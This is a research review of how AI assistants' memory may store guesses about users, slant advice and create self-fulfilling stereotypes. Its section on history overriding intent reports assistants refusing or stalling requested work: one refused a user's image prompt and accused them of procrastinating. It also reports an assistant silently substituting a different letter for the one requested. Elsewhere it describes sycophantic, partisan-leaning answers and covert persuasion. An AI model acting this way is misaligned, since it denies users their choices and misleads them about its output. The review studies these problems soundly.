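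Probes trained on real conversations have the same limitation. For Llama and Gemma, the best of these probes scored about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups, where chance would give about 0.5. They were trained to predict users' actual traits, so they could miss a stereotyped guess by the model that was often wrong. A better test would apply probes trained on stated identities to real conversations and check whether the readings predict the advice when topic is held constant. None of these studies of advice did that. The dashboard took readings from real users' conversations, but its probes were trained on synthetic ones.

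### The second link in ordinary use

For a stereotype to become self-fulfilling, the model must first infer something about the user from a cue. In a single ordinary conversation, models seem to infer race, gender and age only weakly or not at all, unless the user states the trait or repeatedly mentions things that models associate with one group. The topic may still change the answer, but in that case the model has made no guess about the user's group for their behaviour to confirm.

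These studies looked only for guesses about demographics, but the model may have guessed something about the user's circumstances instead. After a conversation about a tight budget, it might represent the user as someone who would settle for less. It might also produce smaller numbers just because small numbers are common in texts about budgeting. Neither reason would justify a lower figure, but the model could take the user's acceptance of that figure as confirmation only if it had guessed that they would settle for less.

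Conversation topics alone could also create a loop, without any guess about the user. A chatbot might suggest a lower salary to someone who has been discussing a tight budget. If they ask an employer for that amount, they could end up with less money and more reason to ask the chatbot about budgeting. If those conversations remain in its context, the next salary suggestion may be low as well. Nobody has tested this. It would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because no expectation would be involved, but it would lower the person's pay in the same way.

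A model that can't infer who a user is from a single conversation could still get a guess from memory. Tonneau and colleagues wrote their explicit labels as memory notes, such as "User is a Black male", and two of the three models then named the user's race correctly about 99 percent of the time. If an assistant wrote a mistaken guess into its summary of a user's chats, later conversations would start with that guess as a stated fact, and models respond far more strongly to stated facts about users than to hints.

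## What deployed assistants remember and how it changes their answers

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save information about their users by default. The language model stays the same between conversations, but the text that the service adds to its input changes.

### How a remark becomes a note

ChatGPT's first memory feature was simple. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the instructions that OpenAI placed at the start of every conversation, which told the model that any text it sent to a tool called "bio" would appear in its input in future conversations.

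OpenAI later added a background process that it calls dreaming. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the saved notes relied on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore, and they went out of date. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also written its own account of each user from their past chats, which can include details mentioned only in passing. The version released in June 2026 updates this account over time, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July changes after the trip to say that they went.

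According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also use custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for personal details when they are likely to improve an answer. It may also use them to write web searches, so memory can affect which pages the model reads before it answers.

Claude writes notes during a chat and sorts them by topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version of this memory feature, which some business customers still have, summarizes their chats every 24 hours. Gemini checks each prompt to see whether saved information or past chats would help, according to Google's *Personalized help from Gemini*.

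Assistants sometimes use remembered details where they aren't relevant. Willison once asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a "Half Moon Bay" sign that Willison hadn't requested. ChatGPT explained that Willison had mentioned being there before. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, call this kind of error cross-domain leakage. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes even for completely unrelated questions. The models then gave more attention to the notes than to the question, where attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input.

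How much a model uses its notes also depends on its instructions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares an ordinary instruction not to force unrelated memories into an answer with an aggressive one to always look for a connection. In the trial described in *Tailored to you*, the model had to tailor its answers to a summary of past conversations without telling participants that it had one. A participant who received an odd answer would have had no direct sign that an old remark had caused it.

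### Why a note can outlast the evidence for it

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which announced a feature that draws on people's Google apps, Google warns users about mistaken guesses. Hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that they love golf, when they go because they love their son. MediaPost reports that Google calls it "tunnel vision" when the model relies too heavily on a personal inference where it isn't appropriate.

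Anyone who looked at the photos might make the same guess, but the note "User loves golf" doesn't include the photos or indicate any doubt.

An assistant's note about a user can lead it to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an assistant gives a 20 percent chance that a user is a beginner at programming, and the user asks a naive question that beginners are three times as likely to ask. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43 percent, and the assistant notes that the user is a beginner. It then writes replies suited to a beginner, which stay in the chat history. If the next update treats those replies as new evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to 69 percent, and another such update would raise it to 87 percent, even though the user has asked only one naive question. A model that took the note as fact would become certain immediately.

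A page of notes can also collect weak cues from a year of conversations that together suggest someone's race, age or gender. Anthropic limits this risk by not storing sensitive topics such as race, religion, health and politics unless the user opts in, and Claude never stores immigration status. That should prevent notes like "User is a Black male", which Tonneau and colleagues used in their experiment. But Claude still remembers the people and places in a user's life, which can suggest the same traits.

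OpenAI and Anthropic both say that a note the assistant saved from a chat can remain after the user deletes that chat. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a detail less often but doesn't delete the source.

Users may not be able to find the note either. OpenAI says that its memory summary may omit details and that the sources shown below an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that users now see individual notes only if they change the setting, because this summary replaced the older list as the default. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with accounts for invented people. The visible memory contained about 20 percent less than the assistants had stored, and traces remained in all five after deletion.

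OpenAI's own tests show that ChatGPT has become better at keeping up with changes in people's lives. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that accuracy on one test rose from 52.2 percent for the 2025 system to 75.1 percent for the 2026 system. OpenAI says the test uses prompts whose correct answer changes over time. An assumption that someone loves golf has no end date to trigger a correction, as a trip does.

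Correcting a wrong guess once in an assistant's memory can fix every later conversation. Claude lets users read and edit each topic in its memory. Some assistants also let people keep a project's memory separate, so that a guess about someone's coding doesn't affect answers to their medical questions. Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software work with ChatGPT, preferred memory limited to a project. But only 12 of the 20 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat, and the rest were unlikely to look for a mistake in what the assistant remembered.

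### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the notes ChatGPT had saved about its users. Eighty regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and gave it to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 notes about 65 of them, about 32 each. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found an explicit request behind only 4 percent of the notes. ChatGPT had saved the other 96 percent on its own, though the search could have missed requests that used different words.

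Fifty-two percent of the notes contained psychological information, most often a wish or a goal. One was about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, and another was about a user who relied on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to their doctors. Such notes describe people's circumstances and state of mind rather than their demographic group, but they could affect advice in a similar way. If an assistant read the note about fear of failure whenever the user asked about jobs, it might keep recommending safer ones.

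Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 percent of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. They base this figure on word overlap, meaning how many of a note's words also appear in the user's chat history and earlier notes. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. The test is generous because every word of that note could appear somewhere in months of chats even if the user had never said they liked Nirvana. The overlap was 47 percent when notes were compared with only the message that triggered them.

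The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the user's history, which is a better test of whether ChatGPT had guessed:

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows total about 185 notes, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some were probably accurate, because ChatGPT had read uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. The Nirvana note counted as weakly supported. When a user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy by adjusting his diet, and that note counted as a logical inference.

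Both notes are based on something the person asked for, so neither is a stereotype. ChatGPT would be stereotyping if it inferred from a user's mention of being Korean that they like K-pop. The study did not sort the notes this way or test whether ChatGPT guessed more often about some groups than others. The remaining 23 percent could therefore include stereotyped guesses, but the study does not show that it does. Even an accurate note that a user is Korean could lead to a stereotyped recommendation later.

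Word overlap rose when the researchers included earlier notes in the comparison, so they suggest that old notes may influence new ones. That would support the self-reinforcing loop in the programming example. However, including earlier notes also made the comparison text longer, and a longer text will contain more of any note's words whether or not old notes influence new ones.

Dash and colleagues did not test whether the notes changed ChatGPT's answers. They studied the older saved notes, which ChatGPT wrote one at a time during a chat. A summary that combines many conversations could contain more inferences, or fewer if evidence from one chat corrects a hasty guess from another.

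### ChatGPT and the 2026 midterms

The best evidence that memory changes answers in ordinary accounts comes from an audit of ChatGPT's answers to election questions. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November midterms, a browser extension sent the same kinds of questions through each participant's own account. Some questions were about where the candidates stood on an issue such as corporate corruption, and others were about whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

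The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way twice, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be due to chance. The repeated runs show how large chance differences are:

effect of memory = average difference (on vs. off) − average difference (off vs. off)

Suppose two answers to the same question without memory differ by 0.5 points on a scale of political slant, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6 points. Researchers who asked each question only once with memory and once without would report a difference of 0.6 points, but memory would account for only 0.1.

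Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. That result doesn't show which way the answers moved, and erratic answers could also increase the difference, so the researchers tested direction as well. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, enough to shift the median answer to about the 54th percentile.

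The judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. The sources and tone were much the same with and without memory, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. A user who read only their own answer would have had trouble noticing the slant.

The researchers call their analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. The evidence that answers lean towards the user's party is also statistically weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence for an overall effect of memory (p < 0.001). With memory off, the model can often still see the user's full name and approximate location, so the audit measures only what memory adds to those cues.

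### A known view or a guessed one

The lean doesn't show that ChatGPT stereotyped anyone. The researchers never gave ChatGPT their participants' survey answers, but participants may have told it their views in earlier conversations. If ChatGPT emphasizes the benefits of tariffs to someone who has said they support them, it is using evidence about that person. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's earlier test of ChatGPT suggests that stated views can be enough to produce a lean, because their two personas had given their opinions. ChatGPT would be stereotyping if it inferred that a user in rural Iowa was a Republican because they farmed.

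The average can't distinguish these explanations. If ChatGPT knew everyone's party and moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards it, the result would match the audit. If it guessed each person's party from their job and hobbies, was right 75 percent of the time, and moved its answers 0.20 standard deviations towards the guess, the average would be

0.75 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10

In the second case, a quarter of users would receive answers slanted against their own party because they didn't fit the pattern. To test for this, researchers could look at Democrats whose notes mention only things more common among Republicans, and vice versa. If the answers they received moved towards the party their notes suggest, ChatGPT would be guessing their party.

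Someone who asks a factual question about tariffs may not want an answer that leans toward their politics, even if the lean is based on their known views. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State, who compared several models with and without memory of 38 people. Memory made the models more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear and to reflect their political views back to them. Princeton CITP cites Chang and Chen (2026) for the finding that personalization can affect a chatbot's answers even when the answers don't refer to it. Users therefore can't assume that memory played no part in an answer that doesn't mention it.

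Experiments with invented profiles come closer to testing stereotypes. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models facts about a user as memories and tested how well the models interpreted emotions. Several models were more accurate when the profile described someone from an advantaged group. As in the experiments with stated identities, the errors came from how the models used the facts.

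Turning memory off would not necessarily help people who defy a stereotype. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested models with questions about users' preferences. Without memory, every model answered fewer than 3 percent correctly, and GPT-4o-mini managed only 1.2 percent when the preference went against a stereotype. These scores are too low to show much about how strongly the models stereotype, but they do mean that a user with unusual tastes has to either repeat them in every conversation or let the assistant remember them.

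## Whether users change in response

ChatGPT can save a wrong note about someone and slant an answer to fit it, but the person may never act on that answer. The chain has two more links. In the fourth, the user's behaviour changes, and in the fifth, the system treats that change as confirmation. Most studies of users cover only the fourth link, and few of them involve stereotypes.

### Five days of personalized advice

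Google DeepMind's trial in *Tailored to you* tests the fourth link. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot had a summary of a questionnaire about the participant's life in one group, a growing summary of their earlier sessions in another, and no information about them in the third.

Most of the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance did not differ between the groups. Participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whether or not it personalized its answers. Personalization didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the chatbot, and they didn't report confiding in it more. Participants did notice the personalization, since they rated both personalized chatbots as knowing them much better than the unpersonalized one.

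After the first session, people in both personalized groups said they were less inclined to follow the advice than people using the ordinary chatbot. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations for the memory group and 0.41 for the questionnaire group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon puts people off. But the memory chatbot had no memories to use on the first day, so it differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions to personalize. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the gap. By the fifth day, the gap for the questionnaire group had roughly halved.

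The number of personal details people revealed per conversation also rose each day, by about 0.16 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.25 with the one that had memory. This matters for the fifth link because the added details give the assistant more evidence about the user, which could correct a wrong guess as easily as entrench it. The results on advice and personal details are both exploratory, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons, so either could be a chance finding.

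Because the models had instructions not to speculate about participants, the trial provides little evidence about stereotypes. It does suggest that a few days of personalization, on its own, doesn't change people much.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A small slant might still add up over months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this and also covers the fourth link. In the trial, 3,160 registered voters in three American states used a chatbot that the researchers had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

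By the end, opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or about 1 percentage point on whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month. People in another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Their opinions moved 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

In the covert group, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people never encountered the subject. This rarity explains only part of the difference between covert and open persuasion, because the estimated effect on people who did get a covert argument was still just 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew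 over time.

These results are a good reason to doubt that any slight, repeated slant must eventually change people. But a guess about a user could have more opportunities to change them. If an assistant takes someone for a beginner at programming, that guess can affect every programming answer they get. Someone who asks what salary to request is also discussing the subject on which the answer may be slanted, which is more like the open conversation than the covert one. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, so the 21 points may not last. In a separate test on views of social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

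### When an assistant overrides a change of mind

An assistant can also influence what people do by carrying out a different decision from the one they made. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines assistants that let their picture of a user override the user's current instruction, and collects 118 public reports of related behaviour. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listing the day's earlier attempts, several of them also called "final", and accusing the user of procrastinating. Reports like this show that the problem occurs, but they don't measure how common it is.

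Yang then tested the third link with six models. Each model spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter, such as one offering Alex the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4. When five of the models, including Claude, got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters. When models complied, 36 percent of their letters contained changes the executive hadn't requested, such as an added apology.

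The third study tested the fourth link with 360 people and an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. Participants managed a fictional $10,000 investment and worked with the assistant on a letter supporting it. They later decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Forty-five of these people (75 percent) sent it. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 53 of 60 people sent it.

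People who got the substituted letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant was questioning their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed them. Some may have been careless, since no real money was at stake, and they could request changes but not edit the letter themselves. Others may have preferred to suspend. At the end, 70 percent of the people who got the substituted letter said they wanted suspension, but so did 43 percent of those in the other group.

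An assistant with memory that recorded these decisions would have noted that 45 people kept their investment open. Eleven of them still said they wanted to cancel, so the note would support a self-confirming belief about them. The letter may have really changed the minds of some of the other 34, which would make the assistant's belief about them self-fulfilling. Yang did not test this fifth link.

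This behaviour is lock-in, because the assistant's picture of the user persists against an instruction. The picture came from what that person had said earlier rather than from a generalization about a group, so this isn't necessarily stereotyping. In 44 of the 49 trials where a model stalled by asking the executive to explain or reconsider, it cited the executive's own earlier statements. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 often resisted rehiring Alex but nearly always wrote the letter that ruled it out, which suggests that some resistance may have been to the decision itself and unrelated to the user. A note based on a stereotype could override an instruction in the same way, but nobody has tested that.

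*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that a model and the person talking to it both changed their opinions more when the model had personal context about that person.

### Predictions and labels that people live up to

An arbitrary prediction can become more accurate just because people respond to it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1, and players could take both boxes or only Box B. Before each round, an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the prediction was "only Box B" and nothing if it was "both". The researchers had fixed the predictions, so some players always got "both" and the rest always got "only Box B". Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

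This covers the fourth link and part of the fifth, since anyone who checked the predictions would have thought the AI was getting to know the players. The improvement came from players for whom the prediction was always "both". Box B was always empty for them, so taking it alone earned nothing, and more of them learned to take both. Like the workers in Coate and Loury's model, they could have been responding to what the prediction made worthwhile, without believing that the AI understood them. A chatbot's guess could have the same effect. If the chatbot explains hard exercises badly to someone it classifies as weak at mathematics, that person has good reason to choose easy ones. But the predictions in the game did not depend on who the players were, so they did not involve stereotypes.

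A visible guess may also change how people see themselves. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) found in *An Audience of One* that an online advertisement can act as a label when people realize the advertiser has inferred something about them. In one of their experiments, described in Ohio State's *targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, people who got an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product because of their online behaviour became more likely to donate to an environmental cause. Petro (2020) tested unflattering advertisements on 120 people in *Adding Insult to Algorithm* and found some evidence that these can also change how people see themselves, at least temporarily.

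These experiments test the fourth link. According to Ohio State, the effect depends on people believing that the advertiser chose them for their behaviour, not their age or gender. An obvious stereotype might therefore have little influence on how users see themselves, but it could have more if an assistant presented it as something learned from their past conversations.

### How people adapt to the machine

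People also change how they speak so that a machine will understand them. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), 28 of 30 African American participants said they modified their dialect when using voice technology. One said they spoke more clearly and avoided slang. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (2022), Black older adults who asked a voice assistant about health compared the experience to code-switching, or changing how one speaks to suit the setting. Both studies concern the fourth link, although the systems may have misheard people without guessing anything about them.

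Some of this adaptation is not specific to dialect speakers. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (2024) reports that adults and children spoke at a higher pitch and in longer utterances to a device than to a person. But speaking at a higher pitch doesn't require people to give up their own grammar and vocabulary.

People may feel less pressure to standardize their language when they type. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents were 14.5 percent more polite and formal than messages to chatbots, and 5.3 percent more grammatical, according to ratings by a Claude model. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examined ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that people moved towards the chatbot's style about as much as they would towards another person's, while the chatbot moved much further towards theirs. These are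 averages over all users, so they could hide a larger change among dialect speakers.

Text suggestions can change people's writing more directly. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts. About half of the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. With suggestions, Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. Their essays about the Hindu festival of Diwali, for example, tended to mention sweets and family gatherings but not the rituals of worship that people described when they wrote without suggestions.

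A classifier that predicted a writer's country from the text was right 90.6 percent of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5 percent when they wrote with them. On emails asking a manager for leave, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. The suggestions supplied about half the text of the Indian participants' essays, so the classifier was partly classifying GPT-4o's prose. Agarwal and colleagues also did not check how people wrote afterwards without suggestions. The experiment therefore covers the fourth link only narrowly, since it shows a change in what people submitted but not in their habits or tastes.

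Even so, a system would learn from the submitted text. GPT-4o defaulted to treating the writer as Western, and its suggestions removed some details that would have contradicted this. A memory system that read the finished emails would find less evidence that the writer was Indian, and a company that trained a new model on them would have fewer examples of Indian English.

Adaptation can also hide a product's failures. Amazon's assistant Rufus failed on 69 percent of questions that left out the verb "is" and 6 percent of those that included it. If one question in ten left it out, the overall failure rate would be about 12 percent. If users then learned to include the verb and only one question in fifty left it out, the rate would drop to about 7 percent. Amazon would see an improvement even though Rufus was no better, and would have fewer failures to help it find the problem.

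Adapting can be a good defence for an individual. Someone who asked OLMo-2 about a salary in standard English would avoid the lower figures it gave when asked in African American English. But users might keep adapting long after they need to. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that users' ways of writing prompts settled early, with less experimenting than one might expect. A user who switches to standard English in the first week may never discover that a newer version of the model understands their dialect.

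### Beliefs that a whole population shares

When many users adapt to a model, the changes can feed back into the next one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn them again from those users. In the paper, lock-in means that a whole population settles on a belief that is hard to dislodge. The work covers how models influence users and then learn from them, but not how models guess about individual users.

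In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. Each person gathers some evidence and also consults the AI, without allowing for the fact that the AI's estimate already includes their own. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

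(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. Above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially and overwhelms anything new that people observe. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. With a single user, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so either the user or the assistant must trust the other's belief more than its own. This is the same double counting as in the example where the assistant took a user for a beginner at programming.

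Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had gathered its views from them. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. However, they were told to update their views after consulting the authority and never received outside evidence, so the simulation illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests it.

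The evidence from real use is mixed. In about 838,000 conversations from a ChatGPT mirror site, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the full year, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. An update may also change what people use a chatbot for, which could reduce variety without changing anyone's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized trials.

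### An experiment that would cover all five links

No known study follows the same users from the cue that prompts a model's guess about them to the point where that guess is confirmed. *Tailored to you* comes closest, but it left out the second link.

A full test could last eight weeks, like the trial of covert persuasion, and use a chatbot with memory to teach beginners statistics. Statistics is a suitable subject because an ordinary exam can measure what people have learned, regardless of the chatbot's guesses about them. The cue could be the name on the account, which researchers would assign at random. The chatbot would receive the name but never mention it in its replies.

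| Link | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Cue | Assign each account a typically male or female name at random |
| 2. Inference | Read the saved notes every week, and apply a linear probe trained on users who stated their gender |
| 3. Answer | Generate extra answers to the same question, with the same name and with the other one, and compare them |
| 4. Behaviour | Record which exercises people choose, and give them an exam outside the chatbot |
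| 5. Confirmation | Remove the name and have a fresh copy of the model estimate each person's ability from the saved conversations |

Suppose the model expects less of people with female names, and the fresh copy rates them lower. If they also do worse in the exam than people with male names, the expectation was self-fulfilling. If they do equally well, it was only self-confirming. To test for lock-in, the researchers could swap half the names in the last two weeks and see whether the assistant's notes and exercises recover.

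Such a trial would need about 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. For d = 0.1, that is 1,600 per group, or 3,200 in total, about as many as Velez and colleagues recruited. But if the name leads to a guess for only one user in three, the average effect falls to a third and the trial needs nine times as many people, nearly 29,000.

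Researchers could start with a cheaper trial that adds a note about the user's ability to randomly chosen accounts, much as Rosenthal and Jacobson planted expectations in teachers. This would test the last three links without waiting for the model to infer anything. If the notes changed nobody's exam results, a much larger trial with names would probably not be worth running.

Planting low expectations could harm participants, so a first trial might plant high ones and compare them with no note. That would be easier to justify, but it might overstate the effect of low expectations, because overly high expectations had more influence in schools than overly low ones. Researchers would also have to tell participants that the assistant's answers might be based on mistaken assumptions about them. People who know this may check the answers more carefully than ordinary users do, which would make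 the measured effect smaller.

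## Training models not to stereotype their users

If a model suggests a lower salary because of an applicant's dialect, that is unfair even if the applicant doesn't end up earning less. Developers therefore have good reason to train models against such differences without waiting for a study of whether the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. They first have to decide which differences to penalize, because a rule that suits salary advice can make medical advice dangerous.

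### Three standards for using identity

An identity-blind standard forbids the answer from depending on who the user is. A consent standard lets the answer depend on the user's identity only when the user has shared that information for use in the answer. A relevance standard lets the answer depend on identity wherever identity matters to the question.

In the United States, the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem is 5 milligrams for women and 5 or 10 for men, because women clear the drug more slowly. An identity-blind assistant that told everyone to take 10 milligrams would give women too much, but it could list the doses for both sexes, since every user would still get the same answer. Under the consent standard, the assistant would use a woman's sex if she stated it when asking about the pill, but not if she had only mentioned it last month while choosing a coat. The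 relevance standard would let it use her sex in either case, and would also let it guess her sex from her first name. If it wrongly guessed that a woman called Jordan was a man, it could tell her to take 10 milligrams, twice the recommended starting dose for women.

Suppose a user asks what to cook for next week's festival. No answer can cover every festival, so an identity-blind assistant would use its defaults, which Pawar and colleagues found lean towards a few countries. Under the relevance standard, the assistant could guess the user's culture from their name because culture matters to the question, but it might then suggest tacos to a user named María who is from Lisbon. The consent standard works best here because the assistant would wait for the user to say what they celebrate.

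The identity-blind standard works well for salaries. The consent standard can fail if an applicant writes that she is a Black woman and asks what salary to request. She may have mentioned her identity to get advice about pay discrimination, but the standard would also let the model suggest a lower salary because of it. The relevance standard protects her only if the developer defines relevance carefully. If employers offer Black women less on average, her race and sex help predict the offer, though they have nothing to do with what her work is worth.

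| Standard | Sleeping pill | Festival recipes | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-blind | Safe if the answer lists both doses | Falls back on the model's default cultures | Same figure for the same qualifications |
| Consent | Right dose if she states her sex when asking | Waits for the user to name a festival | Could lower the figure for someone who mentions her race |
| Relevance | Right dose if the model knows her sex, risky if it guesses | Allows a guess from a name | Depends on what counts as relevant |

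A combined rule handles all three cases better. It would let an attribute change the answer only if the attribute matters to the question and the user has stated it at some point. That would rule out some useful guesses, such as inferring from the American spelling "color" that a user asking about a football means the brown American kind. It would also rule out guesses that protect a child who has lied about their age, so a developer would need exceptions for guesses that prevent serious harm.

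### Deciding when a difference matters

Jin and colleagues suggest three questions for deciding whether implicit personalization is acceptable, each from a different school of moral philosophy. A consequentialist would ask whether the personalized answer does more good than the ordinary one, for whom and over what period. A deontologist would ask whether using the person's background breaks a law, such as a privacy or discrimination law. A contractualist would ask whether people would accept the practice after discussing it, and whether users know about it and have consented. They add that if the system stores the background, developers must also consider who could use it later and for what.

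The three questions can conflict. In one experiment by Jin and colleagues, imaginary users stated a belief and then asked an unrelated factual question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered about 89 percent of the questions correctly for users who had stated something true, such as that the earth is round. Its accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower for users who had stated something false. An answer that fits a user's mistaken beliefs may please the user at the time but harm them and others. The researchers recommend judging such cases one by one, but they don't rank the three questions, and training requires a decision on every example.

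Most fairness tests have used the identity-blind standard. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 tests and found that a model could do well on 32 by ignoring differences between groups. It argues that ignoring them is often a mistake, because what the law requires and the harm an insult does sometimes depend on the group. For example, American employers must make reasonable allowances for religious dress, so a shop with a no-headwear rule may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab.

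They wrote eight tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the groups differ in a way that matters, and in the other half they don't. Two measures summarize the answers:

difference awareness = right group named / all questions where the difference matters

contextual awareness = right group named / (right group named + answers that single out a group when the difference doesn't matter)

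A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on the first measure. A model that names the right group whenever the difference matters, but also singles out a group whenever it doesn't matter, scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. So training for either measure alone would produce a poor model.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones, where random answers score 0.33. Among the ten models, all from 2024, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that neither sex was when instructed to be fair. Instructions to notice differences improved difference awareness but lowered contextual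 awareness.

Four of these eight tests concern facts and four concern values, such as whether an occupation should try to recruit more Black Americans. People who disagree with the values behind a question will also disagree with its answer key. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing only the tests whose values suit the purpose. The tests also ask about groups in general and leave out medical differences, so a model could pass all eight and still give a woman the wrong dose.

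Models may recognize relevant differences better than these scores suggest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that a model that has to judge relevance and answer the question in one step tends to default to treating everyone alike. They had ten models first decide whether a group difference mattered, then answer with that decision in view. On the four tests about values, this gave the highest difference awareness of the five prompting methods compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But that count doesn't include contextual awareness, and a model can raise its difference awareness just by singling out groups more often. Even giving the models the correct decision in the first step did not always improve their final answers.

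### What the developers' rules say

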